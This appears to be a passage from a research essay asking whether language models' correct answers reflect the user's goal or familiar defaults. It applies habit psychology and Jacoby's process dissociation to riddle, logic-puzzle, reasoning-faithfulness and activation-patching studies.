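The psychologist James Reason studied the errors people make when their attention or knowledge runs short. In *Decision Making in the Real World*, a talk for pilots, he explains that when the mental processes needed for a correct response are "under-specified", the mind defaults to a more frequent and familiar response. For example, he asks who said that the lamps were going out all over Europe and predicts that most of his audience will think of Winston Churchill, although it was Sir Edward Grey who said it.

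James Reason names two automatic ways of searching memory. Similarity-matching finds something that resembles the present case, and frequency-gambling picks whatever has come up most often. They correspond closely to a model's memorised and base-rate answers.

Reason was interested in errors, so his example is an incongruent item, one where the default answer is wrong. If he had asked who offered "blood, toil, tears and sweat", the same process would have correctly produced "Churchill", and a listener who knew the speech would have given the same answer.

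### Did training favour the default because it served people's goals?

The defence of defaults assumes that a default became likely because it was useful, which is more plausible for some defaults than for others. The solution to a famous puzzle is common in training text largely because people pass on solutions that work. But pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, whether or not the text was useful to anyone. GPT-3 tended to answer "America" to factual questions because the word is common, and a model that keeps answering 42 doesn't help a user who wants a random number.

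Later training that rewards correct answers fits the argument better, because it strengthens a default whenever the default is right. But to apply the argument to a particular answer, we would have to know which kind of training shaped the default, and researchers can rarely trace this.

The past goals behind a model's defaults also belonged to other people, those who wrote its training text or rated its answers. In her dissertation, *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, Felletti (2023) suggests that a habitual drive to work has a goal because the driver once set out to reach the workplace and developed the habit by doing so. A model's defaults are more like the marching that an army drills into its soldiers. In *Introduction: Habitual Action, Automaticity, and Control*, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) repeat a story about Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba who got off the plane and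 marched away in perfect formation, as the army would have wanted them to do on a parade ground.

The phrase "goals like the present one" is also ambiguous. Washing a car 50 metres away is like buying a gift card there in that both are short trips, but only the first errand involves the car. A defender who can choose the comparison afterwards will always find some past goals that the default served. Wood, Mazar and Neal object similarly to the view of the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska that goals drive all human action, including habit. Suppose a professor walks to an entrance that he knows is closed. On this view, a leftover goal of using the old entrance must have outweighed his current one. Wood, Mazar and Neal reply that no experiment could refute this, because if researchers rule out one goal, someone can always propose another.

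### Reliable answers without control

If a default became likely because it served a well-defined class of goals, its success is in a good sense no accident. The post *Are routine actions rational?* on the Cognition and Culture website discusses Brett, who routinely opens the fridge when he wants a beer. If the routine generally gets him what he wants, one can call it rational to follow it, even on the rare occasion when he should have remembered that there was no beer left. According to Bermúdez and Felletti, the philosopher Santiago Amaya likewise holds that a history of success can count as evidence in favour of acting on a habit.

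But a history of success supports the habit as a general policy, and a policy can be reliable even if the goal in a particular case has no effect on the answer. Suppose 100 people ask two models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Ninety-five want to buy a gift card and five want to wash their cars. The first model always says "walk" and is right 95 times. The second considers each person's errand but makes a mistake one time in ten, whatever the errand, so it is right about 90 times.

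The first model is more reliable, and a user with no other information would do better to use it. But if one person who wanted a gift card had a dirty car to wash instead, the first model would still answer "walk", while the second would probably switch to "drive". If half of the 100 people had wanted to wash their cars, the first model would have been right 50 times and the second still about 90. The first model's high score depended on the kinds of errand people happened to have.

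Training explains why the first model says "walk" and why that answer is usually right. When 95 of 100 errands call for walking, we should expect a correct "walk", so it is misleading to call every correct default lucky. But training doesn't explain why the answer is right for this person, since the model would have said "walk" even if that had been wrong. A correct default can therefore be predictable without being guided by the goal.

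### Can past goals stand in for a present one?

The defence also assumes that if past goals selected a response, goals of that kind guide it now. Philosophers disagree about a similar question, whether habitual acts are intentional.

Pollard's *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) starts from everyday explanations, such as saying that someone missed a turning because she carried straight on "out of habit". Pollard thinks habitual acts are intentional. According to Felletti, he holds that they have goals of their own, as when a person enters a dark room and turns on the light. He also holds that the person can stop at any moment and do something else. Felletti objects that digestion has a goal too, so having a goal can't be enough to make an act intentional. Di Nucci also counts habitual acts as intentional, because the person guides them and could correct them.

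David Chan, by contrast, argued in 1995 that habitual acts are actions, with their own feeling of agency, but are not intentional. Felletti takes a middle position, that habitual acts are controlled but not intentional. The causal theory would then still hold, but only as an account of intentional action.

A third group focuses on what people know about their own behaviour. Lieke Asma, Annemarie Kalis and Dawa Ometto follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that people act intentionally when they know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. Bermúdez and Felletti point out that slips are a problem for this view. The soldiers thought they were hiding their identity, so on this view they apparently didn't march intentionally, although their habit clearly guided them.

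Most of these philosophers require something that is present when the person acts, such as the ability to intervene or knowledge of what they are doing. Katsunori Miyahara and Ian Robertson's updated version of the American pragmatist John Dewey's view is closest to the argument from training. They hold that a driver can get home intelligently without representing a goal at all, relying on many connected habits and a road with clear signs and lanes. But this driver still responds to the road as it is that day. When a model has lost track of the errand and answers "walk", its response is more like what they call an unintelligent habit, which has few such connections and tends to produce rote repetition.

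Amaya gives past success a larger role, but in his account a present intention comes first. A person intends to have breakfast, and habit supplies cereal as the usual way of doing so. The person doesn't need to believe that cereal is a good means, because the habit already links the intention to the act. This may be the best model for a default that counts as guided. If someone asks for the capital of Poland and the request leads the network to retrieve "Warsaw", a present goal has called up a stored response. The same could be true of a recited puzzle solution, provided that the network first identified the puzzle as the familiar one. In a fallback, the step from the goal to the stored response failed or never happened, so the present goal didn't select the response, though past goals may explain why it was available.

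### Noticing and stopping

Habits and model defaults both depend on familiar surroundings. Wood and Neal describe a study of students who moved to a new university. Habits such as reading the newspaper broke down when the move changed the setting where students performed them. Models likewise made fewer errors on altered puzzles when Malek and colleagues replaced the familiar story with a new one.

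They differ most in what can happen once a response has begun. *Force of Habit*, a post on an LSE blog, describes a daydreaming cyclist who sets off along his usual route to work when he means to go somewhere else. He can stop as soon as he notices. In *The Addict in Us All*, Dill and Holton (2014) draw a similar lesson from the treatment of habits such as nail-biting and thumb-sucking. The most effective therapy teaches people to monitor the habit and replace it with another response, and the monitoring seems to matter most. According to Dill and Holton, a craving differs from a habit in that it keeps its force after the person becomes aware of it.

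People are also fairly good at catching this kind of error. According to Reason's *Human Error* (1990), people usually detect slips in routine tasks quickly and effectively, but often need outside help to discover that they have misunderstood a problem.

A model that replies with a single word has no later step in which to notice anything, but models that write a reasoning trace do, and they sometimes correct themselves, as Qwen3-8B did in the question about the defective bicycle. Still, noting the relevant detail helps models less than it helps the cyclist. The models Jang and colleagues tested often noted how a puzzle had changed and then went back to the familiar version anyway. Yan and colleagues' instruction to read problems literally helped only a little.

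A person who has walked to the car wash without the car will probably remember the mistake next time. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it will give the next user the same advice unless its developers retrain it or something in the prompt changes the answer.

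## How can guided answers be told apart from defaults that happen to be right?

On a congruent item, a model gives the same output whether it works the problem out or falls back on the default. Changing the problem, the goal or the network can make those outputs differ. Such changes can show roughly how many right answers in a large group were defaults, but it is harder to tell whether one particular answer was.

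### Process dissociation

Psychologists who study memory have a similar problem. Someone who completes the word stem "wat–" with "water" may remember the word from a list they studied, or the word may simply have come to mind. In 1991 Larry Jacoby introduced the process dissociation procedure, which estimates how often each happens.

Jacoby and his colleagues had already shown that remembering something and finding it familiar can push people towards opposite responses. In an experiment that Balota (2026) describes in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, participants read aloud 40 names of people who weren't famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. The experimenters then told them that none of these people were famous and asked them to pick out the famous names from a new list. Anyone who remembered reading a name could reject it. Participants who had read the names while monitoring a series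 of digits found them familiar but couldn't remember why, so they were more likely to call those names famous than to call unfamiliar ones famous.

Payne (2008), in *What Mistakes Disclose*, explains how Jacoby turned this conflict into a measurement. In one test, participants complete each stem with a word from the list, or with the first word that comes to mind if they can't remember one. In another, they have to avoid words from the list. Suppose they remember 40% of the words, and a forgotten word still comes to mind 30% of the time. They will give a listed word for 58% of the stems when trying to (40% plus 30% of the remaining 60%) and for 18% when trying not to. Subtracting 18% from 58% gives the 40% they remember.

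Congruent and incongruent items allow the same comparison without different instructions. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*, for example, applies it to a task in which people see a face and then identify an object as a gun or a tool, so that a racial stereotype either agrees or conflicts with the right answer. For a language model, let R be the chance that it works the problem out, and D the chance that it gives the default when it doesn't. Then

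P(correct answer on a congruent item) = R + (1 − R)D

P(default answer on an incongruent item) = (1 − R)D

Subtracting the default errors on incongruent items from the accuracy on congruent items gives R. Dividing the default errors by 1 − R gives D. The share of correct answers on congruent items that were defaults is

(1 − R)D / [R + (1 − R)D]

Critics have mostly objected to Jacoby's assumption that the two processes are independent. Balota reports that Curran and Hintzman found correlations between the two estimates, and that Jacoby and Shrout blamed these on averaging across people or words. This dispute matters little for estimating the share of right answers that are defaults, because the subtraction gives R even if the processes are related, as long as each works equally well on both sorts of item, which is a strong assumption.

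Payne also warns that the equations don't guarantee that R and D measure what they are meant to measure. Researchers have to check this with changes that should affect only one of them. According to Balota, a review of 20 studies found that factors such as divided attention and old age changed the estimate of conscious memory by 0.24 on average and the estimate of familiarity by only 0.002. A distractor could provide a similar check for language models. If it disrupts reasoning without strengthening the default, R should fall and D should stay the same.

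Searches turn up no study that applies process dissociation to a language model's own answers. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) involves language models but uses the method to measure people's moral inclinations. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) tests models for automatic and controlled processing, but does so by measuring how much repeating a word makes it easier to process. Repetition helped base models, which have had no instruction tuning, regardless of the text between the occurrences. In instruction-tuned models, the effect depended on the context. Switching off attention heads that retrieve earlier occurrences of a word sharply reduced the effect only in the base models.

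### The riddle results as an example

Fascendini and colleagues didn't analyse their riddles in this way, but their figures allow a rough illustration. The genuine riddles are the congruent items, and the models got 84.9% of them right. The altered riddles are the incongruent items. The models got 49.3% of those wrong, and in 90.8% of the wrong answers they had looked for a trick. If we treat those answers as defaults, the rate of default errors is 0.493 × 0.908 = 0.448. Then

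R = 0.849 − 0.448 = 0.40

D = 0.448 / 0.60 = 0.75

share of correct answers that were defaults = 0.448 / 0.849 = 53%

On these assumptions, slightly more than half of the correct answers to genuine riddles were defaults that happened to be right.

The models differ widely, which the average doesn't show. Fascendini and colleagues don't report how many trick-seeking errors each model made, so the following table counts every wrong answer to an altered riddle as a default. This gives the lowest R and the highest share of defaults that the equations allow.

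| Model | R | D | Highest share of defaults among correct answers to genuine riddles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.78 | 15 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same R, so under the equations, the whole difference between them comes from D. That fits the finding that Opus could recite many more of the riddles.

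However, R is probably not the same for genuine and altered riddles. If it were 0.40 for both, reasoning would solve about 40% of the altered riddles, but the models got 50.7% right. About five points of the difference come from trick answers that the lenient scoring accepted. The rest could be lucky guesses, or reasoning may work better on altered riddles because they have no trick to find. If reasoning does work better on them, R for the genuine riddles is below 0.40 and more than 53% of the correct answers were defaults.

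The 53% could also be too high because a model that looks for a trick may invent a new pun instead of recalling the old answer, and a new pun won't always solve the genuine riddle. If only half of the trick-seeking errors repeated the old answer, R would be 0.63 and the share of defaults would fall to 26%.

The count could also miss some recalled answers. Five of the 30 genuine riddles have answers that the scoring key classes as literal, such as "a sponge" for something that is full of holes but holds water. A model that still answered "a sponge" when an altered riddle asked for something *not* full of holes might not count as having looked for a trick. Recording whether each wrong answer repeated the original riddle's answer would remove much of this uncertainty. But even a precise estimate for the whole group wouldn't identify which correct answers were defaults.

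### Logic puzzles with one statement changed

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares each solved puzzle with a slightly altered version. The puzzles are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say about one another. A program alters each puzzle by replacing one statement, or part of one, making sure that the solution changes while the difficulty stays about the same.

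The memorisation score is

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves after the change. If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles but only 30 of those 80 after the change, its score is 50/100, or 0.5. A low score is good news only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves almost nothing also gets a low score.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. Memorization scores on the training puzzles reached about 0.5 for puzzles with eight people. Changes to the logic produced higher scores than most changes to the wording. When puzzles were changed so that knights always lie, the models got almost everything wrong, and Llama's memorization score was about 0.8. The models may have defaulted to the usual meaning of "knight" here, rather than recalled a particular puzzle.

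A positive score doesn't prove that a model has memorised anything. Suppose a model solves any puzzle of this kind 70% of the time by reasoning, and its success on one version is unrelated to its success on the other. Its score will be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without any memorisation. Scores on unseen puzzles provide a baseline for such errors. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models generally scored higher on their training puzzles than on new ones.

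The same training also improved reasoning. Accuracy on new puzzles rose as the models memorised more of the training puzzles, and training on puzzles with one number of people usually helped with puzzles involving a different number. So a model that recalls the answer to a puzzle might also have been able to solve it.

### Changing the goal

Researchers can also change only the goal. They could keep the wedding story in the prompt but replace the gift card with a dirty car. If the answer is still "walk", the errand probably didn't determine the model's original answer.

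Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, make this idea more exact in their definition of intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

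The definition suggests a test for a model that tells someone with a dirty car to drive to the car wash. The user could add that the dirty car is already there and that they would be driving their other car. Walking would then work just as well, so a model that recommended driving in order to get the dirty car there should change its advice. A model that recommends driving whenever it is asked whether to walk or drive will still recommend driving.

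Ward and colleagues also argue that intention depends on the particular circumstances. In one example, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine happens to choose the minefield anyway, the spy gets the desired result without intentionally causing it. Similarly, an errand may guide a model's answer in a short prompt but not in the middle of a long story. The test therefore has to keep the story and change only the errand.

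Ward and colleagues use their definition to infer the intentions of language models from behaviour, but this assumes that an agent adapts to changes as well as possible, and only when it gains by doing so. A distracted model doesn't meet that condition, so if it fails the test, it may still have a goal representation that the distraction kept from affecting the output.

The definition also concerns the reasons for a decision, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from whether an action is intentional. In their version of the story about the nephew who unknowingly runs over the uncle he plans to murder, Louis loses control of the car because he is nervous. They explain that Louis didn't intend this death because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. If he had recognised his uncle and then lost control from nerves, he would have wanted and foreseen the death without deciding to lose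 control. To apply the definition to a model's output, researchers would similarly have to know whether the output came from anything like a decision.

### Removing or corrupting the written reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on up to six tasks. They define "necessity" as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and "sufficiency" as the share that produce the same answer on their own.

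On school arithmetic, removing a sentence from the written reasoning changed the answer 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, but only 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 1.4% for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi solved 96% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and only 2% when it had to answer directly. A low rate of changed answers therefore doesn't show that the written reasoning was useless, let alone that the answer was a default.

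One reason is that Basu and Chakraborty gave the model the whole problem again along with the remaining sentences, so it could work out a missing step again. It may not need any written steps for an easy item, such as deciding whether the film review "very, very slow" is positive or negative. Its answer could still depend on the review, and so be guided.

Necessity can also look high because a program misreads the model's answers. At first, Claude Opus appeared to have a necessity of 73% and an accuracy of only 27% at sorting news articles by topic. Basu and Chakraborty then found that their program had mistaken topic names mentioned in passing for the model's answers. After they corrected the program, necessity fell to 3.5% and accuracy rose to 86%.

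In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted the reasoning as faithful if the insertion changed the later reasoning or the answer, and if each part of the output agreed with the earlier parts or explained why it departed from them. The output without the insertion also had to be coherent. Across seven tasks and twelve openly available models, 49.7% of cases failed.

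Some failures were "silent corrections", in which the model reached the right answer without explaining why it had abandoned the flawed argument. That answer must have come from something other than the written argument, perhaps a default or a calculation the model didn't write down.

Passing the test isn't always a good sign either. A model counts as faithful if it accepts the flawed argument and gives the wrong answer, although this looks much like distractor capture. It fails if it points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, because the insertion changed neither its conclusion nor its answer. The test shows whether a model's answer follows the text in its context, but a goal can guide an answer without that text.

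The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend more on their steps. Han and colleagues found that adding it to earlier fine-tuning reduced faithfulness from 60.1% to 46.3% in one family of models and from 61.4% to 50.9% in another. Their comparison is better controlled because it uses different versions of the same model, while Basu and Chakraborty mostly compare models that differ in many ways. But both findings may be right, because a model could depend heavily on its own steps and still respond incoherently to a flawed argument that someone else inserted.

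### Tracing tokens back to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, look for signs of memorisation in individual tokens. Their method, STIM, takes the model's 20 most probable tokens at a given point and counts how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training text. If the model's ranking of these tokens closely matches their ranking by frequency, the token at that point gets a high memorisation score. Two other scores use how often the 20 tokens occur in the same training texts as important words from the prompt or from the model's earlier output.

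In one example, a model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The score based on the words just before the answer was 0.81, while the score based on the prompt was 0.03. This suggests that the model wrote a common phrase instead of counting.

Correct reasoning steps scored higher than wrong ones on familiar kinds of input, but lower on unusual input, such as numbers written in base 2. We would expect this pattern if memory supplied the right answer on congruent items and the wrong answer on incongruent ones. It also makes a high score on a correct token hard to interpret. After "3 × 4 =", the token "12" is both the right answer and a very common continuation, so it would score high whether or not the model had calculated it.

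Even for finding errors, the method is only moderately accurate. In steps known to contain an error, the highest-scoring token was one of the wrong ones 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random. The method also needs a searchable copy of the training text, which is available for very few models. Li, Chen and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training text is public.

### Replacing the goal inside the network

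A more direct test changes the model's representation of the goal. Researchers would run the same model on two prompts that contain the same wedding story but different goals, one involving a gift card and the other a dirty car. They would record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, on the dirty-car prompt, then copy the ones that represent the goal into the gift-card run. If the answer changed from "walk" to "drive", that would show that the goal representation can control the output even with the story present.

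If the answer stayed the same, the errand might have had no influence, or the researchers might have copied the wrong activations. They could check by making the same replacement without the story. If the answer then changed to "drive", they would know that the copied activations can carry information about the errand, and that the story had kept it from affecting the answer.

Copying activations from an undistracted run of the dirty car prompt into a distracted one could also show where the goal was lost. If this corrected the answer, the story had probably stopped the network from representing the errand properly. If it didn't, later steps may have failed to use the representation.

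This technique, usually called activation patching, is well established, but Han and colleagues point out that it requires access to a model's internals. So outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. It is also easier to apply to a one-word answer than to a long reasoning trace, where the model can restate the original task many times after the replacement.

### Backups that give the same answer

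A guided answer can look unguided if the model would give the same answer by default. Suppose a model uses the errand to work out that the person should walk, but would also say "walk" by default. If researchers delete the errand, the answer stays the same, and they might wrongly conclude that the errand had no influence.

Basu and Chakraborty consider a version of this problem, in which a model has several independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, so that removing one sentence changes nothing. They argue that this is implausible for GPT-5.4 because its necessity of 0.1% in judging film reviews would require at least 1,000 such lines. Their argument doesn't rule out backup lines of reasoning, because two are enough to make necessity zero. If removing a sentence breaks one, the other still gives the answer.

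Replacing the goal is a better test than deleting it. If the errand becomes washing the car, a model should switch from its default answer, "walk", to "drive" if it uses the errand, and keep answering "walk" if it ignores it.

Researchers can also measure the answer's probability, not just whether the answer changes. In the earlier two-answer model, the correct answer has a probability of 0.999 when reasoning and the default both favor it, and 0.88 with the default alone. If deleting the errand lowered the probability from 0.999 to 0.88, that would show the errand had contributed, even though the answer stayed the same.

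A backup can also make a default look guided. If another part of the network would correct a recited answer whenever the puzzle changed, the model would pass any test that uses an altered puzzle. Passing is the right result on Frankfurt's view, but the wrong one if guidance requires the goal to contribute to the actual answer. To test for that contribution, researchers would have to check whether the goal representation affected the answer in the original run.

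### Tests that distract the model

Changing a model's prompt, trace or activations can itself disrupt the model. An altered goal may be longer or stranger than the original, and a trace with a missing sentence may not make sense. Activations copied from another run may form a combination that the network never normally produces. Any of these could cause a fallback, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the original answer was a default too.

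The usual remedy is a control change that is just as large but shouldn't affect the answer. The control has to use an incongruent item, where the right answer differs from the default. If a dirty van replaces the dirty car, the model should still say "drive". If it switches to "walk", the change of wording is disruptive in itself. Replacing the gift card with an air freshener can't reveal a disruption, because the right answer remains "walk" and a disrupted model would also say "walk".

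The same applies to replaced activations. Researchers could copy the activations that represent the errand from one prompt about a dirty car into another, differently worded one. The answer should stay "drive", and if it doesn't, the copying has damaged the computation.

### A test for idle, disruptive and cueing goals

A test can show that an answer was a default without showing whether or how the goal affected it. The goal may have had no effect, it may have cued a memorised answer, or its wording may have disrupted the computation. Changing only the goal can't distinguish these cases, because the model may repeat its default in all of them.

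In a better test, researchers would take a correct answer that might be a default and write an incongruent version of its prompt, changing as few words as possible. For example, the gift card would become a dirty car, or the boat in the river puzzle would become big enough for everything. If the model repeated its old answer, the researchers would then try three changes to the incongruent version, one at a time: removing any irrelevant story, stating the goal in plain words, and retelling the problem with unfamiliar characters and objects.

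The change that corrected the answer would indicate the cause. If the answer changed to "drive" once the wedding story was removed, the story had caused the fallback and the goal had not been guiding the answer. If it changed to "drive" once the tangled sentence about the errand was replaced with a plain one, the wording of the goal had interfered. If the answer put everything in the boat once the wolf, goat and cabbage were replaced with three unfamiliar objects, the familiar request had triggered the old solution.

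With many such items, process dissociation could check the diagnosis, because each cause should affect R and D differently:

| Role of the goal | Change that should correct the incongruent version | Expected effect on R and D |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Removing the irrelevant story | The story lowers R and leaves D about the same |
| Disruptive | Stating the goal plainly | The tangled wording lowers R and leaves D about the same |
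| Cueing | Retelling the problem in an unfamiliar way | The familiar wording raises D |

Estimates of D would have to count only answers that repeat the specific default, since the riddle results show how much including other errors can shift the figures. Each prompt would also need many runs, because a model that samples its answers can switch from "walk" to "drive" by chance.

On some prompts, the default answer will have more than one cause, such as a tangled request in the middle of a long story. Removing the story or rewording the request might then not help unless both are done. To detect this, researchers would have to test every combination of the three changes, which makes eight versions of each incongruent item and eight of its congruent partner.
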